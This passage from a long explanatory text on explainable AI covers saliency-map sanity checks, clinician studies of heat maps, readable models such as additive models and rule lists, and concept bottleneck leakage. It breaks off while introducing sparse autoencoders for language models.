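The heat map is brightest at the bottom right, where the model found the most evidence of pneumonia. Both upper cells are blank, although the upper left counted strongly against pneumonia and the upper right had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. But evidence against the diagnosis may be just as important to a doctor deciding whether to believe it.

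Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The networks in the original paper produced grids of 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray that covers 35 centimetres of the patient's body, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres across, wider than many nodules.

Even a sharp heat map would show only which part of an image influenced the model. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software highlights a lung nodule and gives it an 87% probability of being malignant. When the patient asks why, the radiologist has no answer. The model might have responded to the nodule's size, density or ragged edge, and the heat map would look the same in each case.

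### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They took trained networks, including one that recognises objects in photographs, and destroyed their learning a layer at a time:

1. Make a heat map of an image, such as a photograph of a bird, with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make a new heat map of the same image.
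3. Scramble the next layer down as well, then the next, making a new heat map each time, until the network has no learned weights left.
4. Compare every new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The researchers also scrambled single layers while leaving the others intact, with similar results. A scrambled network can no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised it should change a great deal. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative values at each step back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies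 that result by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail.

If a heat map barely changes when the model's weights are randomized, it cannot explain anything the model learned during training. A hospital using such a method would get almost the same picture from a good pneumonia model and an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from methods that failed this test strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines in an image without using any model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a doctor might well mistake those outlines for evidence of medical reasoning.

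Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The bird remained visible in these maps after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once when it was calculated to distinguish pixels that counted for the output from those that counted against it. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the photograph. A black pixel has the value 0, so it gets no importance whatever its gradient is. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, such a method can highlight only the digit.

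In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 3, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM again produced maps clearly different from those of a properly trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare the test with assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

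Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map could still highlight the wrong things. Failing may also be less conclusive than it seems, because the result depends on the images, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). If a photograph contains one object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are weak evidence against the method. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images, highlighting the relevant object for the trained models and giving a visibly different map for the random one. One failed test is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a method for all purposes. But a hospital also cannot rely on results from photographs of birds, and would have to repeat the test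 on its own model and X-rays.

### Comparing heat maps with experts' markings

Researchers can also compare a heat map with the place where experts see the disease. The CheXlocalize dataset contains chest X-rays on which experts have outlined the abnormalities. *MedicalPatchNet* tests a chest X-ray model that analyses the image in patches to make its outputs easier to explain. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the heat map falls inside the experts' outline. The patch-based model diagnosed almost as well as a conventional network, with an average AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908 on the ten conditions in CheXlocalize. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random image with a condition above one without it.

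Hit rates depend partly on the size of the finding. A point placed at random would hit an enlarged heart that fills 25% of the image a quarter of the time, but would hit a nodule that fills 1% only once in a hundred. More importantly, the hit rate measures whether a map agrees with an expert (its plausibility), not whether it reflects what the model relied on (its faithfulness). Suppose a model detects pneumonia from a metal marker that technicians place beside very sick patients. A faithful map would highlight the marker and score a miss, while an unfaithful map that always highlighted the lungs would often score a hit.

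A low hit rate can therefore mean either that the map misrepresents a good model or that it correctly represents a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. To find out which, a researcher could cover the highlighted area and run the model again, just as one can delete words from a text to test whether they mattered.

### Whether heat maps help clinicians catch mistakes

A heat map that correctly shows a model relying on the wrong part of an image is useful only if someone acts on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took the online survey. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether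 each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

The clinicians assessed the first two patients alone, as a baseline. For the next six, they saw an AI model's predictions, and for the last, they saw advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

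Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith), the university's account of the study, describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

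| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | baseline | 73% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | 64% |

Biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than good predictions improved it. In every 100 assessments, clinicians made about 11 more mistakes with a biased model than without AI, and the heat maps prevented only about two of them, which was not a significant improvement. Most of the drop in accuracy without heat maps came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to correct this.

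Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the heat maps obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. She suggests that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A clinician shown a highlighted collarbone has to realise that the map shows what the model used, that a collarbone cannot reveal pneumonia, and that the prediction is therefore worthless. The clinician might instead assume that the heat map is slightly imprecise.

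The heat maps showed a real fault in the model, but they did not help the people who saw them. This failure differs from that of the letter with the false explanation about an applicant's income. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough on its own for clinicians to review a recommendation in the way the American exemption assumes.

The study has limits. Clinicians may be more careful with real patients than in an online survey. The participants were younger than average, and they were clinicians who make treatment decisions, not radiologists, who might understand the heat maps better. But expertise may not protect against the tendency to defer to AI. Ankolekar cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists of all experience levels more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis on mammograms.

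Deference also affects patients' legal position. Ankolekar notes that most medical AI falls outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because a clinician formally makes the decision. This reason becomes weaker as clinicians defer more to the model. A patient could try to use the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores to argue that the clinician drew so strongly on the model's output that the output was itself the decision.

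### Newer explanations

The evidence since then is more mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image. The prediction raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

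*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a larger benefit from explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own. Seventy-six dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 82.6%) and 82.7% with explanations added (80.3% to 85.0%). The intervals overlap, but the study compared each dermatologist's results with and without explanations, which is a more sensitive test, and the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

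This is some evidence that explanations in a doctor's own terms work better than heat maps, although the studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. If the dermatologists always saw the explanations after the plain predictions, some of the gain could come from a second look.

Average accuracy can rise without people getting better at catching a model's mistakes. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI model about 20 patients, and the model is correct on 15 of them while she is correct on 5. If she always keeps to her own opinion, she gets 5 right. If a persuasive explanation makes her give way every time, she gets 15 right but no longer catches any of the model's mistakes. With a worse model, the same explanation would lower her accuracy. Jabbour's study could separate these effects because it included models that were deliberately made inaccurate.

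Other studies cannot distinguish better judgment from greater agreement with the AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so agreeing with it was always right, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Another of the eight studies in the systematic review surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM explanations high ratings for understandability and trust, but high trust is desirable only if the model is reliable.

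Counterfactual explanations that use altered images are a promising alternative. In a randomised study of 118 people, participants understood, trusted and liked these explanations more than those from LIME and a heat-map method. But the participants were not medical experts, and their ratings don't show whether the explanations improve diagnoses.

The best sign that explanations can help people overcome a wrong prediction comes from people without medical training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, participants interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, their answers shifted towards the correct one after they saw the explanation for the AI's mistake. The researchers think the explanations prompted participants to reflect on their own judgement. Doctors, who have more knowledge but less time, might react differently.

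### An experiment with everyday photographs

Judging a model from its heat maps may be harder in some fields than in others. Selvaraju and colleagues showed people without special training the heat maps of two networks for everyday photographs. The networks made identical predictions, but one was more accurate overall, and people could tell which one from the maps. Anyone can see whether a map labelled "dog" highlights a dog, whereas deciding whether a shadow on an X-ray matters takes years of training. The participants' task was also easier than the clinicians' because they compared two networks and did not have to decide whether to overrule one of them.

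The maps in this experiment came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that later failed the randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can ignore a network's learned weights but still depend on its architecture, and that may have been enough for people to tell two networks apart. So the experiment shows that heat maps can help people make a good choice between networks, but it does not establish that the maps explained how either network recognised a dog.

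### Testing a model instead of explaining it

One response to these results is to ask for better tests of medical AI instead of explanations. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs before anyone understood how they worked, because trials had shown that they helped patients. On this view, a hospital should treat an AI model the same way, by measuring how often it is right, for which patients, and whether doctors who use it make better decisions.

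The experiments give this argument some support. The neurosurgeons gained 5.2 percentage points from the AI's predictions and only 0.8 from the heat maps, so a modest improvement in the model could be worth more than the explanation. Jabbour also recommends careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them. That would have protected the clinicians in her study, who failed to detect the bias on their own. If explanations require a less accurate model, as Ankolekar says they sometimes do, the result is more missed diagnoses.

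The main objection is that a trial covers particular patients and machines. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia. It X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, which prints a small label in the corner of the image. It uses this machine for 180 of the patients with pneumonia and 80 of those without. A model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the label is present would be right about 180 patients with pneumonia and 720 without, an accuracy of 90%. At a second hospital that has the same share of pneumonia patients but uses portable machines for everyone, the model would diagnose pneumonia in every patient and be right only 20% of the time.

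A faithful heat map would highlight the label, and might therefore reveal the problem before the second hospital bought the model. Selvaraju and colleagues report using Grad-CAM in this way, to identify bias in a dataset and obtain a model that generalised better. (A well-known model of pneumonia risk, which the next section describes, shows how much developers can find when they can read the model itself.)

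Supporters of testing can reply that a trial at the second hospital would also have revealed the problem and measured how serious it was. But nobody can run a trial at every hospital before every change of equipment, and it may take months to learn which diagnoses were right. A heat map is available immediately and can suggest a test, such as covering the label and running the model again.

A developer who examines hundreds of maps and sees the same corner highlighted every time is much more likely to recognise the pattern than a doctor who sees one map during a busy shift. Jabbour's results are strong evidence against relying on the doctor, but they don't show whether developers and auditors could do better.

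Some changes would not show up in a heat map. If a new scanner produces slightly brighter images and the model has learned to associate brightness with disease, the heat map has no single spot to highlight. It might cover the lungs and look normal. The hospital would find the fault only by continuing to compare the model's predictions with what its patients turned out to have.

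## Prediction models built to be readable

Heat maps and SHAP values describe a model after it is built. A developer can instead build a model that people can read without a separate explanation. The usual objection is that readable models predict less accurately than black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. If this is true, an explainability requirement that rules out black boxes would reduce accuracy, which in medicine can lead to deaths.

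### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started from this trade-off when it launched a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. It wanted models that were easier to explain but performed about as well. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) illustrates the trade-off with a chart of performance against explainability. Deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability, and decision trees are at the opposite end. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", and Rudin points out that no data went into it and its axes have no units.

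Eleven teams worked on the problem. Some altered deep networks to learn more explainable features, some built more structured models, and some fitted a simple model to a black box's inputs and outputs. For example, the company Charles River Analytics looked inside trained networks for concepts that people understand, added or removed those concepts, and built a causal model of how the output changed. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. According to DARPA's *explainable artificial intelligence* page, the planned final product was a library of software tools.

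The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The plan was for people to perform a task with an AI system that gave full, partial or no explanations, or with a state-of-the-art system that could not give any. The teams would then measure how well people performed the task and whether they were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, and trusted it when they should.

By July 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part, according to slides by DARPA's Matt Turek (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). They preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could worsen their performance. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. That is more optimistic than Jabbour's finding that heat maps rarely kept clinicians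 from being misled by a biased model, but the slides include no effect sizes to compare with hers.

One result contradicts the chart. A technique from Berkeley used explanation methods to check whether an image network based its answer on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct the answer if not. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. But most of the listed conclusions concern how people use explanations, and do not settle whether a readable model has to be less accurate.

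### One curve per input

The strongest candidates for a readable model without that cost are generalised additive models. A logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so the score rises or falls with the input in a straight line. An additive model replaces the straight lines with curves:

g(E[y]) = β_0 + Σ_j f_j(x_j)

Here E[y] is the probability of the outcome, such as death, and g converts it into log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. β_0 is the baseline, and f_j is the curve for input j. A reader can look up any value of an input on its curve and see how much it adds to the score, as with a lender's table of points.

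Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used this kind of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They also included a few pairs of inputs, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Cancer, for example, may affect young and old patients differently. The training algorithm first finds the best curve for each input, then looks for pairs that account for the remaining errors. The model uses 46 single inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. People can view each pair as a coloured grid.

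A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about a patient raises or lowers her score, the total is −0.85, and her risk is

1 / (1 + e^0.85) = 0.30

or 30%. This breakdown is faithful, because adding up these numbers is how the model reaches its prediction.

### The asthma pattern

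The pneumonia data came from a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could identify which patients doctors should admit to hospital and which they should treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A method that learned readable rules was less accurate, but it produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

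The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used a model with this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment they needed.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment and appeared to be at low risk. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

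Twenty years later, the additive model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The rule-based method had found no rule about chest pain. Caruana believes the old neural network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease without anyone knowing, according to AAAS's account of his talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

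An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose the patient with the 30% risk also has asthma, and the model subtracts 0.4 for it. Her predicted risk falls to 22%. Deleting the term brings it back to 30%, and changing it to +0.4 raises it to 39%. The editor has to rely on medical knowledge to choose, because the data contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to show which is right.

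Removing asthma from the data and retraining is riskier than editing the curve. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining a model without an input changes the curves for correlated inputs. Wheezing is also one of the 46 inputs, so the new model might subtract points for wheezing instead.

This case is a good argument against testing medical AI instead of explaining it. If developers had tested the model on other patients from the same hospitals, it would have done well, because the asthma patients there had also received intensive care. The edited model would probably have scored slightly worse. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit would have exposed the mistake, but only by endangering asthma patients.

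Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment. So a reader needs to know a model's purpose as well as its curves to judge whether it is correct.

### What readability cost in the hospital data

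Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for chest X-rays. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single curves | yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
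| Random forest | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Of the models in the table, the additive model with pairs was the most accurate for pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees for readmission. The table omits the neural network from the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues say it beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset. That would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the additive model or slightly ahead.

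### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same model in readable form, so nobody would need the black box, and that any other explanation must be wrong about the black box in some cases.

A defender of SHAP could reply that it is meant only to describe how a score differs from a comparison group's, not to replace the model. That description can be exactly right. Rudin would call it a summary of the model's predictions rather than an explanation, which seems fair, since a lender can have a correct summary and still not know what the model would do with the next applicant.

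She calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her argument would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again. Comparisons on fixed data, like the one DARPA's chart seems to depict, omit this benefit.

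In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a competition asking entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. It won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports that it was as accurate as the black boxes.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should ban a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Neither Regulation B nor the EU AI Act contains either rule. Companies would resist the ban because they profit from keeping their models secret. It is hard to charge for each prediction if customers can copy the model onto an index card.

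### Three rules and COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with this list of rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
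3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the predictions. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes how the algorithm, CORELS, builds lists one rule at a time and discards any beginning that cannot lead to the best list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of people, for a total of 0.37. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 36%, its total is at least 0.38. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules did not cover, so they cannot undo those mistakes, and CORELS can skip every list that begins this way. Trying all the lists could take longer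 than the age of the universe, but with these shortcuts CORELS found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS are equally accurate on the Broward County data, with similar rates of false positives (predicted arrests that never happened) and false negatives (arrests that the model missed). But anyone who reads the list can see that its first rule treats young men and young women differently, and a defendant can object to that.

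A short list of factors also reduces clerical errors. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three factors.

The comparison is better evidence about secrecy than about complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that people could read the formula if the company published it. The result therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy by accepting a secret formula. To argue that complex learned models do no better, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, which found standard machine learning about as accurate as readable models.

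### Why many models are equally accurate

Many different models can be equally good at the same prediction task. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that when there are many good models, at least one is probably readable.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes this argument formal, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates it. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, just as a staircase with a few steps can stay close to a smooth risk curve. If there are so many good models that they include some complex model and everything within δ of it, then the simple model near it is also good. If there is room for four such neighbourhoods, with centres at least 2δ apart, there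 are at least four good simple models.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the large number of good models to noise. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, sex and criminal record, and the police later arrest 40 of them. A model given only this information about each defendant must make the same prediction for all 100, so it gets at least 40 wrong, however complex it is. When outcomes depend mostly on things nobody recorded, making a model more complex can improve its accuracy only a little.

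A developer can check with little effort whether a simple model is likely to perform well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, there are probably many good models, and a simple one may be among them.

The argument shows that a simple model exists, but not that anyone can find it in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of real data and found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. In the proof, "simple" also means only that the model belongs to a smaller mathematical class, so a judge might still find it unreadable.

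The Rashomon effect also means that two rule lists can be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular defendant. Rudin considers having a choice of models an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. The defendant may reasonably ask why they didn't pick the other one. With a readable model, she can see the rule, but that doesn't show it was the only reasonable one.

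### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Many use the explainable boosting machine, a later version of Caruana's additive model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models on survey data about heart disease. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8430 and 0.8439 for two boosted-tree methods, 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. These differences are well within 0.005, the margin the researchers had set in advance as negligible. Another pretrained model, TabPFN v2, scored 0.0042 lower than the explainable boosting machine, which the study attributes to the limited sample of data TabPFN v2 was given. The explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took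 about 19 minutes. The study attributes high accuracy in this field to inputs that reveal the answer, not to the type of model.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, ahead of two boosted-tree methods at 0.9174 and 0.9168. But 16 of the datasets were artificial, and its lead was largest on those. The averages imply that one of the boosted-tree methods was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real datasets. More compact readable models did worse, averaging between 0.905 and 0.912, so the trade-off in this study was between accuracy and compactness.

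Two other results are less favourable to Rudin. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that the explainable boosting machine beat a boosted-tree method on problems with numerical answers, but still did worse than the best black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. Given 1,000 pairs of people, each with one person who had the outcome and one who did not, the black box would order about 17 more pairs correctly. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with post hoc explanations performs well, since it keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown.

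The gap of 0.017 may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The additive model in that study used splines, which are smooth curves that can miss sudden changes in risk. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that a spline-based additive model was only about as accurate as logistic regression. Including a boosted additive model with pairs could have given a fairer estimate. Even so, nobody can assume that a readable model will be as accurate as a less readable one on a new dataset. Rudin's weaker proposal, that organisations report both accuracies, would show the difference in each case.

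### Curves that are hard to read

Some models that are readable in form are hard to understand in practice. In the pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate shows high risk at 10 to 30 beats per minute and at 125 to 200, but it gives no real information in between. This is because 91% of patients in the data have a heart rate of 0, which meant it either wasn't measured or seemed normal, and none has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A doctor who didn't know this could easily misread the curve.

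The inputs can also be opaque. The pneumonia model uses findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. If a neural network supplied that finding, the additive model would show how much the finding added to the patient's risk, but not what in the image led to it. Similarly, a lender can use a readable formula that includes a credit score another company calculates by a secret method. The applicant will then learn only that the score counted against her.

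Length is a further problem. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, which would take 74 hours to read at one minute each. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms for each patient by how much they add to the patient's risk, and say that often fewer than 100 matter. One patient had a 93% predicted risk of readmission, mainly because of many recent hospital stays. The sorted list gives a doctor a faithful explanation of a single prediction, but it doesn't give a developer the full review that exposed the asthma pattern. A similar error about a rare illness could stay hidden among the thousands of unread terms.

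Rudin suggests another way to keep individual explanations short. A lender could refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The whole list would be too long for most people to read, but each refused applicant would need to see only the condition she met.

### Images and named concepts

Readable models have much more difficulty with images than with tables. A table column such as age already means something, but a single pixel doesn't, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images. Text raises a similar problem, and the next section covers attempts to build language models with simpler internals.

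For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of earlier sparrows, and its score for that species is a weighted sum of those similarities. She reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. The network does use these comparisons to compute its prediction, but it also learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer who sees two matching heads cannot tell whether the network matched their colour, their shape or the background.

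Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use concepts that people have named. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them, they have two parts:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into scores ĉ for concepts such as "cloudy area" or "fluid around the lung". The second part, f, predicts the diagnosis ŷ from those scores alone. To train the model, people must label each example with its concepts as well as the right answer. A doctor can then see which concepts the model found, correct one that is wrong, and get a new prediction.

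This works as intended only if the concept scores measure only the concepts they are named after. Suppose all of 100 X-rays show a cloudy area, and 50 of the patients have pneumonia. A model given only the presence or absence of a cloudy area could do no better than 50%. But g produces a score between 0 and 1, and training rewards g for scores that improve f's predictions. It may learn to give the patients with pneumonia 0.95 and the others 0.85. Both scores correctly indicate a cloudy area, but f can separate the two groups perfectly with a threshold of 0.90.

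Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that people can then no longer read a concept's score as the probability that the concept is present. A doctor would take 0.85 to mean that the model was a little less sure about the cloudy area, when that score actually decided the diagnosis. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes cases where models are highly accurate even though their concepts contain no information about the answer.

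*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

Λ = max(ACC_f − ACC_optimal, 0)

where ACC_f is the model's accuracy and ACC_optimal is the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the true concepts. In the example, Λ is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The paper also notes that leakage can make corrections harmful. If a doctor confirms the cloudy area in every X-ray by setting its score to 1, the model diagnoses pneumonia in all 100 patients, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

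Checking the accuracy of the concepts does not reveal the problem, since the model in the example labels every cloudy area correctly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a better test. Researchers start with the concepts least related to the answer and train two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the labels, they contain information beyond the concepts.

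*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses one remedy, which is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f uses it. In the example, both groups would then have a score of 1. This would remove the leak but also lower accuracy to 50%, because "cloudy area" is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. Experts could add more concepts, but they would have to think of them and label thousands of images, and some of what distinguishes the patients may have no name.

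A developer can also add a side channel that passes information from the image to the final prediction, bypassing the named concepts. This can restore the accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault. But nobody can read what passes through the side channel, so a doctor who corrects every concept may still get the wrong diagnosis and have no way to find out why.

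## Language models trained to have simpler internals

Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, are even harder to understand than image models with side channels. They have up to billions of parameters, and the effect of a word depends on all the words around it, so nobody can draw one curve per input. Some researchers try to describe the computations of a finished model, while others change the training to make those computations simpler.

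### Why a language model is hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and update the list in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a collection of neurons processes the information at each token. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and produces a number called its activation.

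Finding out what each neuron responds to is rarely enough to understand a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot give each concept its own neuron.

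Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, with law as (1, 0), cooking as (0, 1) and French cities as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active in both legal texts and texts about Lyon, so no single label fits it. Activations of (0.6, 0.8) could mean either a French city or a mixture of law and cooking. If few texts combine law and cooking, the model rarely confuses the two cases, and it represents a third concept without another neuron.

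### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing in a finished model. It converts the model's activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, which in this field means a concept inside the model and not an input such as income. In a common version, training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

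‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

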